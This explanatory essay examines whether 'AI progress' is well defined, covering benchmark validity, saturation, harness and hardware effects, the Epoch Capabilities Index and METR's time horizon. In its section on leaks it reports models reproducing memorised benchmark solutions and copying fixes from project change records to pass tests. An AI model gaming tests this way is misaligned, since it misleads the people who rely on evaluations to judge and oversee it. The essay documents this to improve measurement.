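# Is "AI progress" well defined? How it is measured and how far it depends on research infrastructure

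## What "AI progress" can mean and what a definition needs

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement over time in AI systems, in what researchers understand about them, or in what people gain by using them. The phrase "AI progress" covers at least four quantities, and in the same year progress can look fast on one and slow on another, though people often talk about its pace as if there were only one.

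Capability progress means that newer systems can do tasks that earlier ones could not, or do them more reliably. Efficiency progress means reaching the same performance with fewer resources, usually less computing. Research progress means that the field knows or can explain more, which is different from publishing more. Economic progress means that people get more value from AI through goods, services and saved labour.

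### One year in four accounts

Most evidence about AI capability comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. One estimate of progress over roughly the year to November 2026 comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, several of which are frontier models, meaning they are among the most capable in existence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores, combined into one index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). By that estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate. METR was confident that the change was not explained by faster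 growth in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) offers one comparison of efficiency. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, scored on par with the company's earlier flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. Most of that saving comes from OpenAI charging a fifth as much for each token (a word fragment that models read or write) of Sol as it charged for GPT-6 Astra. A company can set prices for commercial reasons, so the lower price doesn't show how much less computing Sol needs.

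Research progress is harder to judge because much of the relevant knowledge is private. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had redacted the details of what was driving the speed-up from METR's report because they are commercially sensitive and could serve other developers as a roadmap. Anthropic's staff may therefore have learned much more in a year than the wider field did.

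Measuring progress by economic value gives yet another answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that the models could "not yet" automate the institute. In November, Epoch tested six models, including two newer ones, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), although the two newer models led Epoch's own capability index.

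However, a system can be worth a lot to its users without replacing an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median researcher's daily use of AI at $2,400 at list prices in October, up 62% in a month. That figure measures consumption, not benefit. Researchers surveyed for the same report said they would trade a median of 30% of their team's computing to keep their coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) for three months. This is closer to a measure of value, but it covers only one company, which builds the product.

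Economists warned of these difficulties before the current generation of models. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a 2019 workshop at Stanford where Daniel Rock noted that AI has high fixed costs and low marginal costs, so investment may be a poor guide to value. Erik Brynjolfsson stressed that adopting AI takes time to raise productivity because organisations are slow to change how they work. Economic value can therefore lag behind capability by years.

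### Which scale a claim needs

Even within one sense of progress, a claim about pace depends on the kind of scale used to measure it. Temperature is the usual example. An ordinal scale gives only order, such as which of two cups is hotter. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences. Celsius is an interval scale, so going from 1°C to 2°C is the same amount of warming as going from 2°C to 3°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because Celsius sets its zero by convention at the freezing point of water. Kelvin is a ratio scale, on which multiples are meaningful, because its zero is absolute zero. The same two temperatures are 293 K and 283 K, a difference of about 3.5%.

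Let *x* be a measurement. On an ordinal scale, any increasing function of *x* would serve equally well. On an interval scale only *ax* + *b* would, and on a ratio scale only *ax*, with *a* positive in both cases. A claim is meaningful if it stays true when *x* is replaced by any function the scale allows.

The claim "This model is better than that one" requires only an ordinal scale. "AI is improving faster than before" requires an interval scale, because it compares the sizes of two gains. If the best models of three successive years score 1, 2 and 3, progress looks steady. Replacing each score *x* with 10 to the power *x* gives 10, 100 and 1,000, which preserves the order but makes the second gain ten times the first. If only the order of the scores is meaningful, "steady" and "accelerating" describe the same data equally well. "Twice as good" requires a ratio scale, and so does any claim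 that capability doubles every fixed number of months.

The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that the two best-known charts of AI progress are essentially the same picture with a stretched vertical axis. One shows a capability index rising in a nearly straight line, and the other shows a steep exponential rise in the length of task that models can complete.

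Percentages avoid the problem only as statements about the score, where zero per cent is a true zero. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed real research tasks without help, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. The first two columns below give its estimates for March and October 2026, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Human working time | March | October | Gain in points | Success rate multiplied by | Failure rate cut by | Odds of success multiplied by |
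|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 2.0 | 30% | 2.9 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 2.7 | 25% | 3.6 |

Whether the agents improved more on the shorter or the longer tasks depends on the measure. In percentage points, the two groups improved almost equally. Proportionally, failures fell more on the shorter tasks, while the success rate and the odds rose more on the longer ones. All four measures are correct, but we can't tell from the data which one tracks ability.

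The essay's explanation is that a score is connected to what people care about by two links, one between the score and the trait that the test measures, and another between that trait and ability in the ordinary sense. Claims about order still hold when both links are loose. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would conclude that she is 50% better. Claims about size need links that are close to laws. Running has such links, so someone who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter.

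The paper calls this a "counsel of despair" about measuring AI capability in general. It is less of a problem for the other senses of progress. Arithmetic operations and dollars have a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one system gets the same result as another for half the computing. That claim requires only a judgement that the two systems perform equally well, which can be wrong because they may tie on one test and differ on the next. Research knowledge, however, has no natural unit.

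### What a definition has to fix

A usable statement about AI progress has to specify what was measured, in which systems, under what conditions and on what kind of scale, because changing any of these can change how much progress is found.

Whether one model is better than another can depend on what is measured. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index, but 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable on the software engineering version. Whether progress has accelerated can also depend on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because a computer can check the answers. It found none on a fourth, WeirdML V2, but could easily have missed one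 because that test had only about a year of earlier data. Progress can also differ between tasks. Over six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty, but they still could not automate Epoch's office work.

The choice of systems matters because the most capable models are often unreleased. METR's study of Anthropic drew on unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), the newsletter writer thezvi accepted that public models alone could support a case for an unchanged rate apart from one jump, but argued that this case fails once the internal models are included. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty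 and colleagues, 2026), a separate METR assessment published later in November, covers public models. The two METR reports can therefore differ and both be correct. However, a chart that combined their data, dating older models by their release and newer ones by the end of their training, would show a jump caused only by the change in dating method.

Conditions include the computing available, the time allowed, the help that people give and the success rate that counts as a pass. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the length of task that benchmark trends imply models can complete 80% of the time with what OpenAI and Google reported from real work inside the companies. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure, which he put at about 16 minutes, and 41 times Google's, which he put at about nine minutes. Part of the gap arises because METR's benchmark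 measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist may need as little as a tenth of that. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests, so the exact multiples are uncertain, but the gap is large enough to remain after substantial correction.

OpenAI's figure for the shorter tasks is an example of a complete statement. The company estimates that the share of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents finished unaided rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. This supports the claim that the success rate on these tasks doubled, but not that the agents became twice as capable. The result also can't be extended to every kind of work inside the company, because success rates varied widely: agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing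 code to run finished models for users.

### Earlier attempts

Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, complained that people arguing about automation or an "intelligence explosion" relied on different theories of progress and rarely spelled them out. He wanted explicit models that could be tested and extrapolated. An analyst would first decide, depending on the purpose, whether to model one system's performance on many tasks, many specialised systems on their own tasks, people and machines working together, or the ideas in the literature. For example, a program that handles language well and another that handles vision well cannot necessarily be combined to replace a worker who needs both.

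Brundage also preferred to speak of "states of the art" in the plural, because the best result on an ordinary consumer computer differs from the best result on the world's largest cluster. Other things being equal, he counted a result as more progress if it took less human tuning or if a non-expert could get it. For economic questions, he added demand, which covers what customers will accept, at what price, and how bad a system's failures are.

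Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, tried to build the record such models would need. Its *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) sorted results into problems, metrics and measurements. A problem is a category of task, such as reading comprehension. A metric is one way of testing it, and ideally specifies both the skill a program should learn and the kind of data it may learn from. A measurement is one program's score at one time. Specifying the data mattered because one set of simple reasoning questions counted as solved with 10,000 training examples per task but unsolved with 1,000.

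The EFF's project could show trends on individual problems, but it had no way to compare progress on one problem with progress on another, so it could not measure an overall pace. It did include an entry for generality, defined as a single system that solved every other solved problem in the document, and marked it unsolved. The EFF stopped updating the collection after 2017.

Some of its labels compared software with human ability, a standard that Eckersley and Nasser themselves called very arbitrary. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* that renews the objection. The article argues that a focus on human-like intelligence still shapes debates about advanced AI, and it calls for rethinking how people understand and evaluate progress.

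David Chapman, a former AI researcher, doubted that AI progress could be judged by a single standard. He argued in *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, on Meaningness, that AI has always borrowed its criteria from at least six fields: science, engineering, mathematics, philosophy, design and spectacle. These criteria cannot be converted into one another. A proof that an algorithm eventually reaches the right answer may be good mathematics but useless as AI if "eventually" means a trillion years on any computer anyone could build. A striking demonstration may succeed as spectacle and still mislead its audience about what else the program can do.

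Chapman's most useful case is the ordinary research paper that reports a slightly higher score than last year's. He wrote that the gain may be engineering progress if people want that problem solved. It is scientific progress only if the researchers understand where the gain came from, and finding out usually means testing many variants of the program on many variants of the task. Parts of the essay have dated. Chapman compared the machine learning of his day to a dishwasher, which is good at one chore and not a step towards a general household robot. Its descendants now complete nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks. His distinction between engineering and scientific progress does not depend on that forecast, and it applies directly to Anthropic's year, in which the company's index reportedly rose almost twice as fast as before. Until someone publishes the reasons, outsiders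 have evidence of capability progress but little new science.

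## What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark score records how one system did on one set of tasks under one set of conditions. A claim of progress requires two inferences, one from the score to the ability tested and another from that ability to what people care about.

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024 and which became a standard test of coding, shows how each can go wrong. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, a model gets a project's code and a description of a fault, and has to change the code to fix it. A computer then runs tests the model has not seen.

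A model that passes 80% of the tasks may not be good at fixing faults in code, because it may have memorized the published fixes or the hidden tests may accept bad ones. Even if it is good at fixing faults, programmers may not find it useful, because much of their job may consist of things the benchmark leaves out, such as working out what a customer wants.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the first problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. It divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step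 mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

Researchers can check construct validity by asking whether the tasks cover every important part of the phenomenon (content validity) and whether scores predict later performance (predictive validity). They can also check that scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and do not closely follow scores from tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a specific format. A model that reasons well but formats badly would lose marks on these, so a gain from one year to the next could come from better formatting.

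The review began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 experts read what remained and kept 445. The experts then answered 21 questions about each benchmark.

Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The last figure matters most for claims about progress, because without an estimate of uncertainty we can't tell whether a small gain is due to chance.

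The choice of questions can also weaken a test. More than a quarter of the benchmarks took at least some of their questions from whatever data was easily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The numbers in such an exam are chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a good score would not predict how well a model calculates with larger ones.

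These percentages are approximate. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which they often use when announcing new models.

A benchmark with low marks on this checklist can still provide good evidence for a narrow claim, even if it is weak evidence for a broader one. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, although they thought leaked questions had probably raised scores over time. They were more doubtful about using it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

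### Ceilings, leaks and faulty questions

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them or measure further gains. The effective maximum may be well below 100%, because some questions may be impossible to pass fairly.

SWE-bench Verified seems to have had such a hidden ceiling. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. The audit covered 138 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Some hidden tests required details that the problem description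 never mentioned. In one case, the tests failed any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, although a programmer could fix the fault without one.

That percentage applies only to the problems that were hard for o3, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The leading models were therefore already close to the highest score they could fairly get, and part of the apparent slowdown may have come from the test.

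The same audit found leaked answers. The tasks come from public code, which developers also use to train models. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over as many as 15 turns to see what they remembered. All three reproduced parts of some problems or their solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on the release notes of a later version of the software. A score above 84% might therefore reflect memory as much as skill. However, the audit does not estimate how many points the leaks added, so we can't tell from it how much of the earlier rise was real.

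OpenAI had a commercial reason to find fault with the benchmark. Anthropic's models had held the top score for most of the benchmark's history, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). But OpenAI's evidence also counted against its own models, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, had also moved its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* described the test as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while a separate panel of engineers found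 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an individual's audit of the whole set, classed 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable.

Some of the broken Pro tests were too strict, which lowers scores, while others were so loose that an incomplete fix would pass, which raises them. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones, and all of them, would score 70%, so at least ten points of the top score came from broken tasks. Loose tests and copying could both have contributed to those points. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Broken tasks could account for at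 most 30 of the 57 points gained, even if models went from failing all of them to passing all of them. At least 27 points therefore came from sound tasks, although copying may have raised scores on those too.

Keeping the questions private reduces leaks but doesn't prevent mistakes in them. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems written and checked by expert mathematicians. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the problems and removed 12, leaving 338. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had errors, and that the audit began with an AI-assisted review. The page also discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which could give the company an advantage over its competitors.

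Repairing a test can change scores as much as a new model does. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. The same model had scored 16% on the original. A chart that put both results on one line would show performance doubling, even though the model hadn't changed.

### Choosing which score to publish

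A sound test can still give a misleading picture if developers take it many times and publish only their best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. If β is a model's skill, the probability that model A beats model B is

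P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

Two equally skilled models each win half the time. The site estimates each β from a limited number of votes, so every rating contains some error. A developer that submits several versions and keeps the highest-rated one tends to pick one whose error raised its rating. If the versions are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chosen version's rating will be too high by 0.56σ on average with two versions, 1.54σ with ten and 1.87σ with twenty.

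Singh and colleagues found that the site let some companies do this privately. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. To measure the effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising, and picking the higher rating is therefore misleading. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

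The size of the advantage is less certain. One passage of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while another gives about 50 points from twenty. With margins of error like those in the experiment, chance alone would add only about 20 points, even with twenty versions. A larger gain would require versions that actually differ in how much the site's voters like them.

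Such a difference is possible because a developer can train a model to suit the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Their data end in April 2025, so the site's practices may have changed, but the statistical problem arises wherever a developer can withhold its worse results.

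### The harness and the machine

Most modern benchmarks require a language model to run in a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions while it works on a task. A score therefore reflects the model, the harness and the computing budget together.

The clearest example comes from September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, tested the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and they score higher if they use fewer moves. The foundation's write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same private set of games.

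The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction, which shortens a long history so that the model can keep working from it. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

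| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap between the harnesses is at least 35 points at every level. The table also shows that how much the computing budget matters depends on the harness. Changing the effort level moved the score by as much as 45 points with the Standard harness and by about three with the Provider Adapter, although scores so close to the test's maximum could hide a larger difference in ability. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every level.

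Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the likely mechanism. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own later tests of Astra were consistent with OpenAI's explanation.

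People disagree about which harness gives the right score. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers get, since these best match real use. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models through the same minimal interface, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. Both positions are reasonable because the two organizations are asking different questions. But using the same harness for every model can still favor some of them, because a model that could keep its reasoning during training may lose more without it than a rival does.

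The main requirement for a claim about progress is to test the old and new models with the same harness. The comparison that spread after Astra's launch set its 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW had published this comparison itself, but its *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the gain was still very large but 37 points smaller than in the popular comparison.

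Less visible choices also affect scores. The Decoder reports a comparison of four software libraries that run GPQA Diamond, a test with a fixed list of questions. The libraries phrased the questions differently and allowed different amounts of randomness in the answers, and one model's score ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch found that its own coding results improved significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its harness, computing environment and limits on model output. It retested key models and removed the older results from its main chart, which keeps the upgrade from looking like progress.

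The computer on which a test is run can also change the score. Coding agents install software and run programs during a test, so they may fail because the machine runs out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks the same and varied only the computing resources, from strict limits to no limits. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones.

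That difference had two causes. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes and did not significantly change the success rate. Beyond that, it let agents solve tasks in new ways. In one statistical task, some models installed many standard packages and ran out of memory before writing any code. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch, which worked within tight limits. The amount of memory the tester provides therefore partly determines which model looks better on such a task.

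The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead of less than three points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. Many leads at the top of coding leaderboards are that small. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since adopted Anthropic's method for setting resources, according to the notes on version 4.0.

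### From the test to the job

Even if a score measures an ability accurately, that ability may not be what people need. METR tested this for SWE-bench Verified by asking four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, whether they would accept 296 fixes written by five models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix they reviewed.

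The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the fixes that had passed the automatic tests. To allow for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR had mixed in 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. After that adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the automatic tests.

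Some of the rejected fixes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others did not solve the problem or broke something else, so passing the automatic tests did not even show that the model could fix the fault. Both inferences therefore contribute to the gap.

The models had only one attempt, whereas a programmer would usually revise a fix after comments, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model it tested dates from 2025. METR also found that scores under human review rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when it looked only at models that were the best available at their release. There is strong evidence that the test overstated the models' usefulness, but the evidence that it overstated their pace of improvement is much weaker,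 and we don't know whether it did.

A broader objection is that benchmarks favour clean tasks with answers a computer can check. Developers who reviewed the SWE-bench Verified tasks estimated that an experienced engineer could complete about 90% of them in under an hour, and that only three would take more than four hours. Epoch AI contrasts these well-defined tasks with the "messy reality" of an engineer's daily work. FrontierMath requires an answer that a short program can return, which excludes problems whose solution is a proof. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written by someone who helped select problems for mathematics competitions, reports that creative problems with a number as the answer are surprisingly hard to write.

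This could bias estimates of progress as well as ability. Checkable tasks are easier to grade and to train on, so benchmarks may concentrate on the work in which AI is improving fastest. METR's result on the rate of improvement is consistent with this but too weak to establish it.

Human judges can assess messier work, but their verdicts can be unreliable. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a group of mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to grade proofs by AI systems. They passed a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, but some proofs were so borderline that the final scores were uncertain. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted. Replacing automatic grading with human judgement can therefore make a test more realistic but make small gains harder to detect.

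### Ranking models with imperfect tests

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a test doesn't have to be perfect to show which model is better. If no model can answer a broken question, it lowers all their scores equally and leaves the order unchanged.

There is good evidence that fixing a benchmark's faulty tasks changes scores more than rankings. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, repaired them, and compared the scores of 19 agents before and after. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. The same seems to be true of FrontierMath. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a secondhand account on a digital agency's website, reports that Epoch's corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly intact.

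The reply works best for faults that affect every model alike. Leaks favour models trained on the answers, selective publication favours the companies that can test most often, and an unfamiliar harness lowers some models' scores more than others'. Any of these can change the ranking, especially among models only a few points apart.

A stable ranking also doesn't mean that the distances between models are right. In Buchanan and colleagues' audit, some agents gained 12 points from the repairs and others gained less. This changed the gaps between agents, on which any claim of acceleration depends, but hardly changed their order.

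## Putting many tests on one scale

No single benchmark can measure AI progress for long. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, although the second was much more capable. Two recent models would both get nearly full marks on an old test of common sense. To compare models released years apart, researchers have to combine tests of different difficulty.

The two best-known attempts are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one number estimated from many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. Both fit the same S-shaped curve to models' results. Whether progress looks slow, steady or explosive depends heavily on how people read that curve.

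### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. Three of the five researchers work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that these numbers determine the score:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

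The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. The curve flattens towards both ends, so a gain of a few points near the top of a benchmark represents as large an increase in capability as a gain of many points in the middle.

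The slope α shows how wide a range of ability the benchmark covers. With α at 3, a model only one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 95%. Such a benchmark separates similar models more clearly than one with a small slope, but it saturates sooner.

The equation makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1, and model A scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. The hard test must then be two units more difficult, which is enough to compare models that took only one of the two. Model B takes only the easy test and scores 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 73%, which puts its capability one unit above that test's difficulty and three units above B's capability.

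Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They adjusted every C, D and α until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The calculation used neither release dates nor training compute, so it did not automatically rank newer models higher. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks for the public index.

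The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling every C and D while halving every α leaves all the predictions unchanged. The researchers fixed the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the public version sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. "Ten per cent more capable" therefore has no meaning on either version. Epoch AI agrees that a value means nothing by itself, but describes the scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive wherever it occurs. This claim, that the index is an interval scale, is the main point in dispute.

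### Can one number describe a model?

Giving each model a single C assumes that models differ mainly in one general ability. There is good evidence that this is approximately true. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on other kinds. Ho and colleagues used R², the share of the variation in scores that a prediction accounts for, to check how well their three numbers reproduced the actual scores. R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

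When the prediction fails, the model is often specialised. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite. A separate Epoch analysis of much the same data found that two components explained most of the variation in scores. The first resembled the index, and the second, which Epoch named "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

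The index also depends on the quality of the scores that go into it. Epoch ran some of the tests itself with consistent settings, but took most of the benchmarks from outside sources, which often used different harnesses for different models. The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it roughly twice the weight, even though no model had answered a new question.

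### METR's time horizon

METR uses nearly the same equation, but measures difficulty by timing people:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)).

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The slope α, which METR writes as β, measures how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

The equation is easier to follow in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It is equivalent to

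odds of success = (h / t)^α.

A model with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 has 1 to 1 odds of success on a two-hour task. Its odds are 2 to 1 on a one-hour task, a 67% chance, and 4 to 1 on a half-hour task, an 80% chance. Its 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50% horizon. METR found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

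*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a particular kind of program. Another 97, mostly involving software, took between one minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and METR averaged the times of the successful ones. For 21 tasks, it relied on its researchers' estimates.

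METR then ran 16 models about eight times on each task. The estimated horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this rate more than the horizon of any one model, because if a suite has unusually easy tasks, every model's estimate rises together.

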